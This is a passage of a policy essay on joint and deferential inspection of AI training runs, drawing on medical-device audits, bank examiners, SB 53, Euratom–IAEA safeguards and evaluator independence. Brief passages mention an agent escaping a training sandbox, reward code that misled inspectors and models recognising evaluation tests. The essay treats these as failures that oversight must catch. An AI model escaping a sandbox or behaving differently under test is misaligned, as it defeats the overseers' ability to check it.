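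All five can order a special audit or conduct one themselves, so authorities can share an inspection without first agreeing how far to trust it. The most interesting rule to copy is Brazil's. Once a manufacturer has failed in this way, Brazil ignores the shared reports until the manufacturer passes a new Brazilian inspection. An AI authority could do the same with a firm that has misled it before, while still relying on the lead for other firms.

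Australia also insists that the audit cover Australian requirements, and its regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), still applies this condition in its guidance, *Use of market authorisation evidence from comparable overseas regulators for medical devices* (2026). Requirements also change. Chen (2026), a consultant, reports that a new American quality rule took effect on 2 February 2026 and that the program revised its audit method at the same time. If only the rule had changed, the FDA could have kept accepting audits against a standard it no longer used.

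The program is less useful to a regulator that wants to go to court. Auditors have to cite the evidence behind each finding, but they don't have to collect it. The FDA therefore takes only advisory action based on these reports and needs its own inspection to support a court case. It can usually return to the factory for that, but Ohio's attorney general can't inspect a checkpoint that the firm has since deleted. A deference rule for training runs should therefore require the lead to keep copies of the evidence, or at least have the firm keep the originals under a preservation order.

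The timetable would also need to change. Auditors must warn the regulators within five working days about the most serious findings, including fraud and threats to public health. They send the full audit package within 45 days of the end of the audit, by which time an 87-day training run could be more than half over. The five-day warning might be barely fast enough for most serious findings in a training run, but a hole in a sandbox would need a phone call the same day.

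By July 2020, Australia had postponed or cancelled more than 130 of its own audits, and the program's auditors were checking more than 3,500 sites against Australian requirements, according to a TGA presentation (2020). This substantially reduced Australia's own audit work, but the figures don't show what the cancelled audits would have found.

### Two examiners in one bank

American banking law takes another approach and puts both authorities in the building together. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau checks whether banks with more than $10 billion in assets obey federal consumer law. Each bank also has a main federal regulator, which the statute calls its prudential regulator, concerned with whether the bank is sound. U.S. Code's *Supervision of very large banks, savings associations, and credit unions* sets out how the two must work:

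1. They coordinate their schedules and examine the bank at the same time, unless the bank asks for separate examinations.
2. Each shares its draft report and gives the other at least 30 days to comment.
3. Each must consider the other's concerns before it issues a final report or takes supervisory action.
4. If their proposed decisions conflict, the bank can ask for a joint statement, which they must provide within 30 days.
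5. If they don't resolve the conflict or produce the statement, or if one of them acts on the matter without the other's consent, the bank has another 30 days to appeal to a panel of three.

The panel has one member from each of the two agencies and a third from another banking agency, chosen by rotation. The first two must not have worked on the disputed decision and must not report to anyone who played a material part in it. The panel decides by majority, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete appeal, and publishes its decision with redactions. The agencies must also have rules to protect banks from retaliation for appealing.

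This is a weak form of deference, because each agency does its own examination and must consider the other's view but need not accept it. It lets each agency hear the other's objections while it can still change the report. For a training run, simultaneous examination would also let two authorities question an engineer in one session and work from the same records, which could change between separate visits.

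This procedure for banks has two weaknesses as a model for AI. First, the comment period, the joint statement, the time to appeal and the panel's decision can take 120 days altogether, longer than the 87-day run. Second, only the bank can start the appeal. A firm has reason to complain when one inspector is stricter than the other, but not when both are too lenient, so an AI version should let an authority appeal too.

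The statute does provide for an agency that fails to act. Another federal agency that enforces consumer finance law (other than the Federal Trade Commission) can recommend in writing that the Bureau act against a large bank. If the Bureau hasn't started proceedings within 120 days, the other agency may start its own. Ohio and the AI Office could agree to the same arrangement with a five-day limit, at least for the powers that both have.

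For banks with $10 billion in assets or less, the main regulator does the examination, and the Bureau may send its own examiners to a sample. At a sampled bank, the regulator must give the Bureau's examiner all the records as the examination proceeds, involve them in the entire process, and consider their views on the scope, the report and the ratings. This is reliance with spot checks, but the checks happen during the inspection rather than afterwards. That suits a training run well, because the logs may be gone by the time a later inspector arrives.

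If the Bureau finds a problem at one of these smaller banks, it can recommend action, and the regulator must reply in writing within 60 days, but the Bureau can't enforce the law itself. An authority that accepts such terms can still inspect but gives up enforcement, which would be a bad deal for a state attorney general.

### California's equivalence clause

California's SB 53 contains a deference rule for AI, though it covers the reporting of critical safety incidents, not inspection (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The rule lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and has reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) joins these two conditions with "or", but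 the statute requires both.

A developer that wants to use the federal standard must tell the Office. It then complies with California's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. Breaking the federal standard also breaks California's law, so the state can still seek a penalty. The Office must revoke the designation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions.

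California gives up its own reporting standard for firms that choose the federal one, but keeps the power to enforce. The duty to revoke means that a weaker federal standard can't quietly replace the state's. The clause can also make voluntary federal guidance binding, because if a developer declares that it will follow the guidance, failing to do so becomes a violation in California.

The clause does less to ensure that California gets evidence, because the federal standard doesn't have to require any report to the state. California might therefore have to enforce a duty without seeing the reports that would show whether a firm had met it. A deference rule for inspections should give the deferring authority a copy of the findings, or at least a right to ask for one.

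There is also no deadline for revoking a designation, and a developer can return to California's standard at any time. A firm that missed a federal deadline might try to switch before anyone noticed. An AI agreement could prevent this with one sentence that keeps each incident under the standard that applied when the firm discovered it.

### What reliance costs in missed violations

We can roughly compare these forms with numbers. Suppose every inspector misses any given violation 20% of the time and a full inspection takes 400 inspector-days. Both figures are invented.

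If a second authority relies fully on the lead, together they miss 20% of violations. If it carries out its own full inspection and its mistakes are independent of the lead's, a violation escapes only when both miss it:

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4%

If the second authority rechecks a random quarter of the lead's work, three quarters of the violations get one look and a quarter get two:

(0.75 × 0.20) + (0.25 × 0.04) = 0.16, or 16%

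Randomly rechecking a quarter of the lead's work takes 100 extra inspector-days and reduces the miss rate by only four percentage points. A full second inspection takes 400 and reduces it by 16 points. Both take 25 inspector-days per point, so random rechecking saves time only because it covers less of the work.

Choosing what to recheck works much better. If the riskiest quarter of the work contains 60% of the violations, rechecking that quarter lowers the miss rate to 10.4% in the same 100 days. Australia does something similar when a company relies on an overseas approval. Duffy (2026), in *Regulatory update from Australia*, lists the grounds on which the regulator selects applications for its own audit: features of the application or device, kinds of device affected by recent reforms, warning signs from devices already on sale, and the company involved. An AI authority could recheck the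 sandbox controls, any stage the firm restarted and anything the lead examined in a hurry. It should also recheck a few items at random, or the firm will learn which parts only the lead inspects.

The 4% is too optimistic, because two inspectors of the same run won't make independent mistakes. They may read the same logs supplied by the firm, or use the same tests, which a model may recognise. The reward code in OpenAI's September run would have misled both inspectors.

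Suppose that for 10% of violations, the firm's records contain no trace, so that anyone who works from those records will miss them. Each inspector still misses 20% overall, so the miss rate for the other 90% of violations must be one in nine. Two full inspections then miss

0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)² = 0.111, or about 11%

This is nearly three times the first estimate.

| Second authority's approach | Total inspector-days | Missed, if mistakes are independent | Missed, if both use the same records |
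|---|---|---|---|
| Full reliance | 400 | 20% | 20% |
| Recheck a random quarter | 500 | 16% | 18% |
| Recheck the riskiest quarter | 500 | 10% | 15% |
| Full second inspection | 800 | 4% | 11% |

A third or fourth inspector with the same records could never bring the rate below 10%, but a second inspector might do so by comparing the logs with the cloud company's bills or interviewing an engineer whom the lead didn't meet. The deference rule should therefore specify what evidence the second authority will use as well as how much it will recheck.

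Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on what a violation costs. If a run contains two violations on average, rechecking a random quarter finds 0.08 more, so it is worthwhile only if finding one is worth more than 1,250 inspector-days. At an assumed $1,500 a day, that is about $1.9 million, or what it costs to leave the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example idle for nine and a half hours. Finding a hole in a sandbox is plainly worth that much and finding a late form isn't, which is another reason to write separate rules for separate parts of the inspection.

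The lead may also work more carefully if it knows someone will repeat part of its work, a benefit of spot checks that these figures leave out. If that reduced the lead's miss rate from 20% to 15% and the second authority's stayed at 20%, rechecking a random quarter of the lead's work would leave 12% of violations undetected instead of 16%, again assuming the two authorities make mistakes independently.

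### Auditors whom the firm pays

Public authorities have few people who can do this work, and private evaluators are already going into AI companies. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from Accenture, a consulting firm, would become its first "embedded evaluators". It promised them access comparable to an employee's, so that they can watch models during training, follow decisions about those models and speak to staff (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In October, Anthropic began giving similar access to a team from METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

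Other developers have made a looser commitment. In the White House accord of 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. The pledge is voluntary, and an authority that wants to rely on one of these auditors can't assume the auditor will have the access it needs or be free to share its findings.

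The companies' main argument is about access. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, but it can show outsiders the evidence and let them publish conclusions. It also says that embedded evaluators don't reduce its responsibility for its models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but thinks funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic also expects developers to use several evaluators at once, and its deal with Accenture isn't exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

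The argument about access is a good reason to read what these evaluators write. Whether to rely on it depends on their independence.

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, set out minimum terms for evaluators in a public letter on the day of the Accenture announcement. They wrote that an evaluator shouldn't be owned or governed by a frontier AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept any payment that depends on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition, on other business. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture the previous December, and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its Claude models. A harsh safety report could hurt sales of a product that another part of Accenture promotes. NPR found that the two companies didn't mention this conflict in their press releases about the evaluation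 deal.

METR is more independent, but not completely. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but it gets free use of their models and early access to unreleased ones, and it has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text.

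Some ties may be unavoidable, as with the outside experts the Commission appoints. An evaluator that takes no fee from the firm still depends on it if the firm can end the evaluator's access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that the companies have all the bargaining power and that only legal mandates for outside evaluation would change this.

Payment by the firm isn't fatal in itself. The researchers' letter rules out fees that depend on the findings, not all fees, and manufacturers pay for every audit under the medical device program. But there the regulators approve the auditors, watch them work and can inspect for themselves. Before an AI authority relies on an evaluator that the firm pays, it should have similar protection:

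- The authority approves the evaluator after seeing its other business with the firm.
- The firm commits the fee and the access for the whole run, so that it can't cut either off after a bad report.
- The authority receives the evaluator's draft at the same time as the firm does, and can see any edits the firm asks for.
- The evaluator reports serious dangers straight to the authority, without asking the firm first.
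- The authority's own staff watch part of the work.

As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, no current arrangement meets all five. Until one does, authorities should only take note of Accenture's findings about Anthropic. But they could rely on METR's published results, with spot checks, where METR has shown its methods and a public body can repeat some of the tests.

A state register of auditors would help with the approval. AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires. The agency would publish information about them and accept complaints of misconduct. Other authorities could use the register to find out who an auditor is, but they couldn't tell from enrolment alone whether the auditor is any good. The medical device regulators learn that by watching audits. A register would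 be of little use under SB 53, which doesn't require an outside audit, although it does require large developers to publish how far third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments.

The field of evaluators is small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide by one estimate NPR reported, so several authorities may rely on the same evaluator. If the AI Office, UK AISI and Ohio's attorney general all accept one METR report, the run has had only one inspection and the miss rate is still 20%. Each authority should tell the coordinator whose work it intends to use, so that at least one authority can choose a different evaluator or send its own people.

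## Running a joint inspection: what Euratom and the IAEA learned

Authorities that don't want to depend on one inspector's report can inspect together. The European Commission's Euratom inspectorate and the IAEA have done this at European nuclear plants since the 1970s. For years they duplicated much of the work, but in 1992 they agreed to share it. By early 1995 the IAEA's inspection effort in the countries concerned had fallen by more than half, although plant closures caused part of the fall.

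### Why two inspectorates visit the same plant

The European Commission was responsible for inspecting nuclear material in Euratom countries before the IAEA was. Under the Euratom Treaty, in force since 1958, it must verify that nobody diverts nuclear material from the use the operator declared. Mildenstein's article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency gives two reasons for this duty. The United States, then the largest supplier of nuclear material, would export it only for civilian use and wanted to be able to trace it. Euratom inspection was also a way to keep Germany from developing nuclear weapons.

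The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections. Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons negotiated a joint agreement with the IAEA, after which both inspectorates had duties at the same plants.

In a joint inspection, Euratom checks whether a company's stock matches what the company declared, while the IAEA checks whether a state could be turning civilian material into weapons. For Euratom, the European Commission can warn a company, place its plant under outside administration or take its nuclear material away. If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission applies to the president of the EU's Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. The IAEA works through governments. Its board can call on a state to act and can report it to the United Nations Security Council.

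### How the first arrangements doubled the work

The agreement required the two bodies to avoid unnecessary duplication. Euratom was to schedule routine inspections in cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors would attend some of them. In practice this took two forms:

- **Observation**, at plants that handled natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium. Euratom's inspectors did the work while the IAEA's watched. To follow everything, the IAEA sent as many inspectors as Euratom did.
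- **Joint teams**, at enrichment plants and at plants that handled plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Inspectors from both bodies carried out the inspection together.

Observing inspections saved little time, because an observer who has to see every measurement must stay as long as the person making it. Joint teams systematically duplicated routine tasks, according to Mildenstein, although Euratom and the IAEA had hoped they would avoid repeated work and disturb operators less.

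The duplication extended to the laboratories. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, officials in the IAEA's safeguards department, described the problem in 1995 in *Safeguards in the European Union*. The IAEA took more than 300 samples during its 1990 inspections in Euratom countries. The two officials assumed that Euratom took at least as many for its own laboratory, for a total of over 600 when about half that number would have been enough. Each body was also developing its own video surveillance system.

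### One job, one person

In September 1991 the two bodies set up a working group, and seven months later it recommended scrapping both arrangements. On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner responsible, signed the New Partnership Approach. Under it, the inspectorates plan inspections together, use the same methods and instruments, share laboratories and cooperate on training. They also follow the principle of "one job, one person", which means that a single inspector from either body does any task that needs only one.

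Under the scheme for ordinary power reactors, each reactor gets one full check of its inventory a year and three shorter inspections at quarterly intervals, plus checks when spent fuel leaves the site. A single inspector from either Euratom or the IAEA can do a quarterly inspection. The scheme covered 40 reactors, so there were 120 quarterly inspections a year. Sending one inspector from each body would have doubled the number of inspector visits from 120 to 240.

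But the IAEA has to be able to vouch for a visit it didn't make. Blix told its board in June 1992 that members would accept a genuine partnership but not the agency delegating its tasks. He said the IAEA must have access to all the information it needed and be able to draw its own conclusions.

The two bodies tried to meet that condition in how they handled surveillance cameras. Euratom's inspectors can install and remove the sealed camera units without the IAEA present. The units are built to reveal tampering, and a separate device records where they are installed and removed. Staff from both bodies then review the recordings together in Luxembourg, so the IAEA relies on Euratom to move the equipment but sees the evidence for itself. When Thorstensen and Chitumbo wrote, the scheme was still at an early stage, and engineers hadn't finished a tamper-indicating device for one of the camera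 systems.

Each body also decides for itself which activities it needs to meet its own obligations. If Euratom is satisfied with a check and the IAEA isn't, the IAEA can ask for more.

### What happened to the inspection effort

The IAEA measures its effort in person-days of inspection, each of which is a day on which one inspector has access to a plant for up to eight hours. The figures below come from Thorstensen and Chitumbo.

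| Where | Person-days a year before | Person-days a year after | Other reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 | None reported |
| A plant making mixed uranium and plutonium fuel | About 650 | 330 | The plant was not fully operating |
| Another mixed-fuel plant | About 410 | 290 | None reported; the IAEA expected a further fall |
| All sites under the agreement | About 3,000 | About 1,200 | Two large facilities shut down |

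Total person-days fell by 60%, but the drop can't all be attributed to the new approach. The three plants account for 825 of the 1,800 person-days saved, and 320 of those 825 came from a plant that wasn't operating normally. The German plant is the best evidence that the new approach itself saved a lot of time.

Even there, besides sharing jobs, the IAEA cut the number of interim inspections to roughly what its own criteria required and sent one inspector to each. Some of the saving therefore came from cancelling visits that neither body needed, which the IAEA might have done without any partnership.

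The figures also leave out Euratom's inspectors. If a Euratom inspector now carries out alone an inspection that both bodies used to attend, the IAEA saves a day and Euratom saves nothing. If Euratom also spent 3,000 person-days a year, for example, and its effort didn't change, the combined total would have fallen from 6,000 to 4,200. That is a 30% reduction, half the percentage for the IAEA alone.

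Person-days also don't show whether the inspectors became worse at finding diverted material. Thorstensen and Chitumbo wrote that verification remained effective, but they worked for one of the two bodies and gave no detection rates. The IAEA could use the time it saved for the inspections it was starting in the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union.

A later reform, integrated safeguards, also reduced inspections and is easily confused with the earlier one. Once the IAEA has concluded that a state has neither diverted declared material nor hidden any, it can inspect less often, for instance by dropping quarterly visits to a reactor. This depends on the wider access that the IAEA gained in the EU in 2004 through the Additional Protocol, an extension of the original agreement. Integrated safeguards have been in place in all EU states with significant nuclear activities and no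 nuclear weapons since January 2010, according to the IAEA's *Agreement Reached on Integrated Safeguards in European Union* (2010). Integrated safeguards can't explain a fall in inspections before 1995, but a figure for inspection effort after 2010 would reflect both reforms.

### What the two bodies still disagree about

The IAEA complained mainly that the old system used far more inspector time than the plants needed. Recent European complaints are about law and timing. Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, warns against taking "one job, one person" so far that the IAEA works without Euratom. The agreement between the two is based on cooperation, and she thinks leaving one partner out would be legally difficult.

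Random inspections have made it harder for Euratom and the IAEA to inspect jointly. Euratom must join some that the IAEA announces only a day or two ahead, so it keeps inspectors on stand-by. This works only if the IAEA supplies additional information. Integrated safeguards reduced the number of routine visits but replaced a predictable calendar with short-notice inspections.

The IAEA and Euratom also differ in the territory they treat as a unit. The IAEA increasingly plans its work for each state as a whole, while EU members have handed responsibility for safeguards on nuclear material to the Commission. When the IAEA looks for undeclared activities, Euratom mostly passes information between the agency and the member states.

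It is also somewhat unclear which documents take precedence. Those that set out the shared tasks are working papers, but the attachments for each plant under the original agreement are legally binding. Mildenstein thinks the attachments should prevail in a conflict, though none has come to light.

Even so, by 2017 Euratom was carrying out about 60% of its inspections jointly with the IAEA, and the two share the cost of equipment. A liaison committee meets every year at senior level and more often at working level. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, said in 2026 that the Commission and member states also run support programmes for IAEA safeguards.

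A recent case shows that two inspectorates can achieve things one might not. IAEA inspectors used their wider rights of access in an EU state and found nuclear material missing from the operator's accounts. The operator had recorded it as used up, discarded or moved to waste, but it was still on the site, badly stored. The IAEA took no enforcement action, but the Commission used its information to issue a formal warning in June 2021. In AI, a testing institute that can find a fault but can't compel a firm to fix it could work with a regulator in the same way.

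### Neighbours inspecting each other

Argentina and Brazil also have a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). They created it in 1991 and signed an agreement with the IAEA the same year. *The landscape of nuclear safeguards* lists ABACC beside Euratom as a regional safeguards body. As in Europe, ABACC and the IAEA coordinate inspections and avoid unnecessary duplication, but each reaches its own conclusions.

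Euratom's inspectors are permanent EU officials, while ABACC borrows most of its inspectors from the national authorities of Brazil and Argentina. This gives a small agency access to experts. Inspectors from each country inspect only the other country's plants.

AI authorities with few specialists could lend them to each other, which would also make it harder for an inspector and a firm to grow too close. But they would have less incentive to do this than Argentina and Brazil, which each had a reason to check on the other's nuclear programme. Ohio and California have no similar reason to distrust each other.

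### What the AI institutes have done together

So far, joint work on AI has consisted of testing models. Besides OpenAI's o1, the American and British institutes tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in late 2024. The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two published the results in a joint report.

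This was closer to a joint team than to "one job, one person", because both institutes covered the same subjects. The overlap had some value, since different tests can catch different faults, but it also left less time for other work in the short period before each release.

In 2025 the American and British institutes divided the work more clearly. OpenAI said in September that the American institute had looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, while the British one had tried to defeat OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The institutes may still have planned these tests separately, and a public inspectorate would need a more formal arrangement to ensure that no area went unchecked.

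A wider network of institutes launched in November 2024 with members from Europe, Asia, North America, Africa and Australia. Its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The network's first joint exercise used a published Meta model. Later ones tested models in several languages in early 2025 and AI agents later that year. The exercises mostly concerned testing methods, because two institutes that run the same test on the same model can get different scores if they word the prompts differently or allow a different number of attempts. Nuclear inspectors dealt with a similar problem by agreeing on common instruments and procedures.

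### What inspectors can't weigh or seal

Nuclear inspectors can weigh the material in a plant and compare the weight with the operator's records. If some is missing, the operator has to explain why. Inspectors can also seal a container after measuring its contents. If they later find the seal unbroken, they know the contents are still inside.

Most of a training run offers nothing similar. If someone copies the weights, nothing goes missing. The sandbox's settings and the model can change as soon as the inspectors leave, so when one inspector checks a network filter for three authorities, the result applies only to the version the inspector saw.

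Chip time comes closest to something that inspectors can balance like nuclear material. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose the firm's logs of training, testing, repairs and idle time account for 69 million. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second for each chip, the missing 3 million chip-hours would be enough for

3,000,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 = 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP

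That is a little under half the EU's threshold of 10^25. The gap could be due to poor record-keeping, but it is large enough to hide a substantial run, so the firm should have to explain it. Inspectors can't tell from the sum what the declared chip time was used for, so a firm could account for all of its chip time and still be training a model in an unsafe sandbox.

Inspectors of an AI training run also have less time to work out a routine. Nuclear plants operate for decades, and those of the same type are similar enough for one scheme to cover 40 reactors. The working group took seven months to recommend the new approach, by which time an 87-day run would have ended, and some types of facility had yet to come under it in 1995. AI authorities should therefore agree on methods for common tasks, such as counting chips or testing a stop mechanism, before they have a particular run to inspect.

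### A checklist for a joint visit to a data centre

This list assumes that the authorities have a lead inspector and a lawful way into the building, which may mean the firm's consent.

1. **Write one plan.** The lead lists every question the visit should answer, the record or test that would answer it, and the authority that needs to know. If no authority needs an answer, the lead deletes the question. The plan should also state which document prevails if it conflicts with an authority's legal duties.
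2. **Give each task to one person.** Choose the person for their skill, and have someone from another authority repeat the riskiest tasks.
3. **Agree on the method.** The authorities settle the sampling rule, test settings and pass mark beforehand. Otherwise, one of them may reject the result and ask for the work again.
4. **Take one evidence copy.** The firm exports each log once, with at least two authorities watching. Each authority records the file's hash on the spot, so it can later confirm that everyone is reading the same file. Every authority that will rely on the copy must be able to examine it without asking the lead to interpret it.
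5. **Record the version and the time.** A result for the sandbox should identify the exact settings tested. The firm then reports any change to them until the run ends, and the authorities decide whether to repeat the test.
6. **Decide who acts on a fault.** An inspector who finds an open route to the internet needs to know which authority can order the firm to close it, and needs that authority's telephone number.
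7. **Draw separate conclusions.** Each authority writes its own findings before it reads the others'. It can still ask for another test if the shared evidence doesn't answer its question.

Suppose a visit has 12 tasks that take half a day each. If three authorities each send one inspector to every task, the visit takes 18 person-days. If only one inspector does each task, it takes six, and repeating the three riskiest tasks adds one and a half. The total is then seven and a half person-days, less than half the original effort, and the firm's engineers explain most things only once.

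## Sharing findings without leaking secrets

After a joint visit, the lead inspector holds logs, test results and notes that other authorities want to read. Some of this material could help a rival copy the model or a criminal break into the firm. Because disclosure can't be undone, the authorities should agree before the visit on what the lead may pass on, to whom and in what form.

### Seven classes of information

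| Information | Who needs it | In what form | Harm if it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the run | Every authority with a claim to inspect it | A notice giving sites and dates | Small: rivals learn the firm's schedule |
| Compute totals | Authorities whose powers depend on a compute threshold | A range, or a yes or no for each threshold | Modest: rivals can estimate the firm's budget |
| Test results | Authorities that judge the model's risks | Scores and methods for most; full transcripts for anyone repeating a test | The firm could train the model on the questions; dangerous answers could help an attacker |
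| Security weaknesses | Whoever can close the hole, and an authority that can make them do it | Full details for them; for others, only that a fault exists and whether it is still open | Severe until the fix, since anyone who knows of the hole can use it |
| Training methods | The lead's specialists | Reading on the firm's premises; written conclusions for others | Severe for the firm: rivals can copy the method |
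| Model weights | Usually nobody outside the firm | Tests on the firm's own machines | Severe and permanent: a thief has the whole model |
| Classified material | Staff with security clearance | Government channels; an unclassified conclusion for others | Damage to national security; the government that supplied it may stop sharing |

Some of these secrets need protection only for a limited time. Once the firm has closed a hole in its network filter, the lead can explain to every authority how the hole worked, so that they can look for the same fault at other firms. A training method, however, stays valuable until rivals discover it for themselves.

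Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that most leading developers in the United States and China probably understand the industry's general technical metrics, so publishing those would change little. They make an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies lack, which may be suitable to share only with the government. They were writing about public disclosure, but the same distinction supports light rules for sharing compute totals between authorities and strict rules for sharing training methods.

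A single document can contain several classes of information. An RL log might show how much compute the firm used, how an agent got out of the sandbox and how the firm designs its rewards. If the lead inspector restricts the whole log because of the reward design, Ohio's attorney general won't learn about the escape. The lead should write up the escape on a separate page that leaves out the reward design.

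### The legal power to share

An official who obtains a secret by legal compulsion usually can't give it to another authority just because that authority would find it useful. The law has to provide a gateway, a clause that lets one body give another certain information for certain purposes.

In the EU, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* imposes a duty of secrecy on the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the AI Act. The duty protects trade secrets, including source code, with some exceptions under EU trade-secret law, such as for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. It also protects inspections and investigations, according to RGPD's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, so an official who warned a firm about a surprise visit would probably break the same article as one who leaked its code. The Act's Recital 167, reproduced by the German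 firm DATUREX, also lists national security, legal proceedings and classified information among the things to be protected.

The last paragraph of *Article 78* allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information, where necessary, with regulatory authorities outside the EU if they have a confidentiality arrangement with the country concerned that guarantees adequate protection. For the run in Ireland and Ohio, this may not cover UK AISI or Ohio's attorney general. UK AISI tests models but doesn't regulate anyone, so it may not count as a regulatory authority. The attorney general does enforce the law, but an arrangement with the United States might not extend to a state office.

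A planner should settle both questions before the run starts. If no gateway exists, the authorities can ask the firm to waive confidentiality for named recipients, though the firm can refuse. Competition authorities often ask for such waivers when several of them review the same merger.

A gateway should also limit what the recipient does with the information. Suppose Ohio's attorney general receives a sandbox log to check whether agents could escape, and finds evidence in it for an unrelated consumer case. If the attorney general can use the log in that case, the firm has a reason to fight every later request. EU competition law lets authorities use exchanged information as evidence only in competition cases, and only on the subject for which the sender collected it. An AI agreement could copy this limit, with an exception for imminent danger.

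Under a rule of originator's consent, the authority that supplied a document must agree before the recipient passes it on. UK AISI could then give the AI Office a test result without worrying that it would reach the EU's 27 national governments. But the same rule could delay a warning for a week while the originator decides. The recipient should therefore be free to send a warning at once that names only the danger and the systems at risk, but should still need consent to send the document itself.

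Secrets can also leak through public-records laws, which give people a right to see government documents. These laws usually exempt trade secrets, but the exemptions vary, so a log that stays secret in Brussels might be available to anyone who files a request in Ohio. The sender should check the recipient's law before sharing anything, and a legislature could exempt the firm's technical secrets while keeping the authority's own conduct open to scrutiny.

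An exemption of this kind may not bind a parliament. In November 2026 an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of officials' emails and texts about an OpenAI incident because a senator requested them, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Officials writing to each other about a firm's security flaws should assume that the public may eventually read their messages.

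### What the firm's lawyers may read

A firm that faces a fine has a right to see the evidence, which may include other companies' secrets, such as a cloud company's bills. The European Commission's July regulation creates two levels of access, both available only after the Commission sends the firm its preliminary findings.

- The firm receives every document that the findings mention, with secrets redacted.
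- Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the firm names in advance, can read the documents on the file without redactions. They may not show them to the firm, and the Commission can require them to read some or all of the documents on its own premises.

In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outsiders. The outsiders may use what they read only in that case or in related proceedings under the AI Act. Any of them who takes a job with the firm, or with another company in the same markets, during the investigation or in the three years after it ends must tell the Commission and give an assurance that they no longer have the documents. This assurance works for a dataset, but they could still remember a training method that fits in a sentence.

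An authority that helps the Commission will want to know whether its letters could end up in the file. The regulation excludes correspondence and internal documents of the AI Board, the member states' authorities and "other competent authorities", but the Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. The regulation also doesn't specify whether an American attorney general is a competent authority.

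The Commission can ask companies to mark the secrets in their documents, and it may treat anything they leave unmarked as open. If it disagrees with a marking, or thinks another interest outweighs secrecy, it tells the company that it intends to disclose the information. The company has one week to object. The Commission can then overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing the information. These rules apply to material obtained for formal proceedings. Article 78 still protects what inspectors learn earlier.

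CCIA Europe (2026), the Brussels arm of the technology trade group, objected to much of this, and to the power to switch off access logs, when the Commission consulted on a draft in April. It wanted to restrict file access to people who need to know, and to let the Commission extend the one-week period for objections when the documents are numerous or complex. The final regulation kept the one-week period. The complaint about timing has some force, since a firm might have to defend thousands of log files at once. CCIA's fear that source code would reach third parties seems weaker, because the unredacted copy goes only to named outsiders under terms the Commission sets.

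CCIA also thought the draft was too lax about the outside experts who test models. It asked the Commission to verify their security and, when their contracts ended, to make them delete what they had received. It warned that an expert who evaluates several competing developers could leak one firm's secrets to another.

The final regulation meets some of these points. The Commission must assess an expert's security protocols before the appointment and can dismiss an expert who fails to maintain them. Experts must also follow Article 78(2) of the Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity and the deletion of data that is no longer necessary. The firm should therefore keep the originals under a preservation order. The regulation does not stop one expert from testing rival models. Because there are so few evaluators, separate teams for each developer would be a more realistic safeguard than a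 ban.

Too much secrecy can also hinder enforcement. A 2025 analysis of Article 78 on Oxford Law Blogs argues that the article only appears to balance the two, and proposes giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. For training runs, this means a firm should be able to contest where and how inspectors read its reward design, but not whether they read it.

### Answering questions without handing over data

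A secure reading room lets inspectors examine training methods without taking the documents away. The firm puts the documents on computers in its own office that have no internet connection and no way to copy files. The inspectors leave with their notes and a hash of each document, so they can tell if the firm later substitutes another version. The firm will want to check the notes for secrets, but that would also reveal what the inspectors suspect. An independent lawyer whom both sides accept could check them instead.

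For many questions, the other authorities need only the answer, not the records behind it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the AI Office receives a run's estimated compute to two significant figures. If California needs to know only whether the run exceeds 10^26 FLOP, the AI Office could reply yes or no, provided it had a legal gateway for sharing even that. Authorities could share answers to other questions the same way. Shavit lists several properties that an inspector could establish from training records, including the share of training steps that used RL and whether the training data contains code for exploiting security holes.

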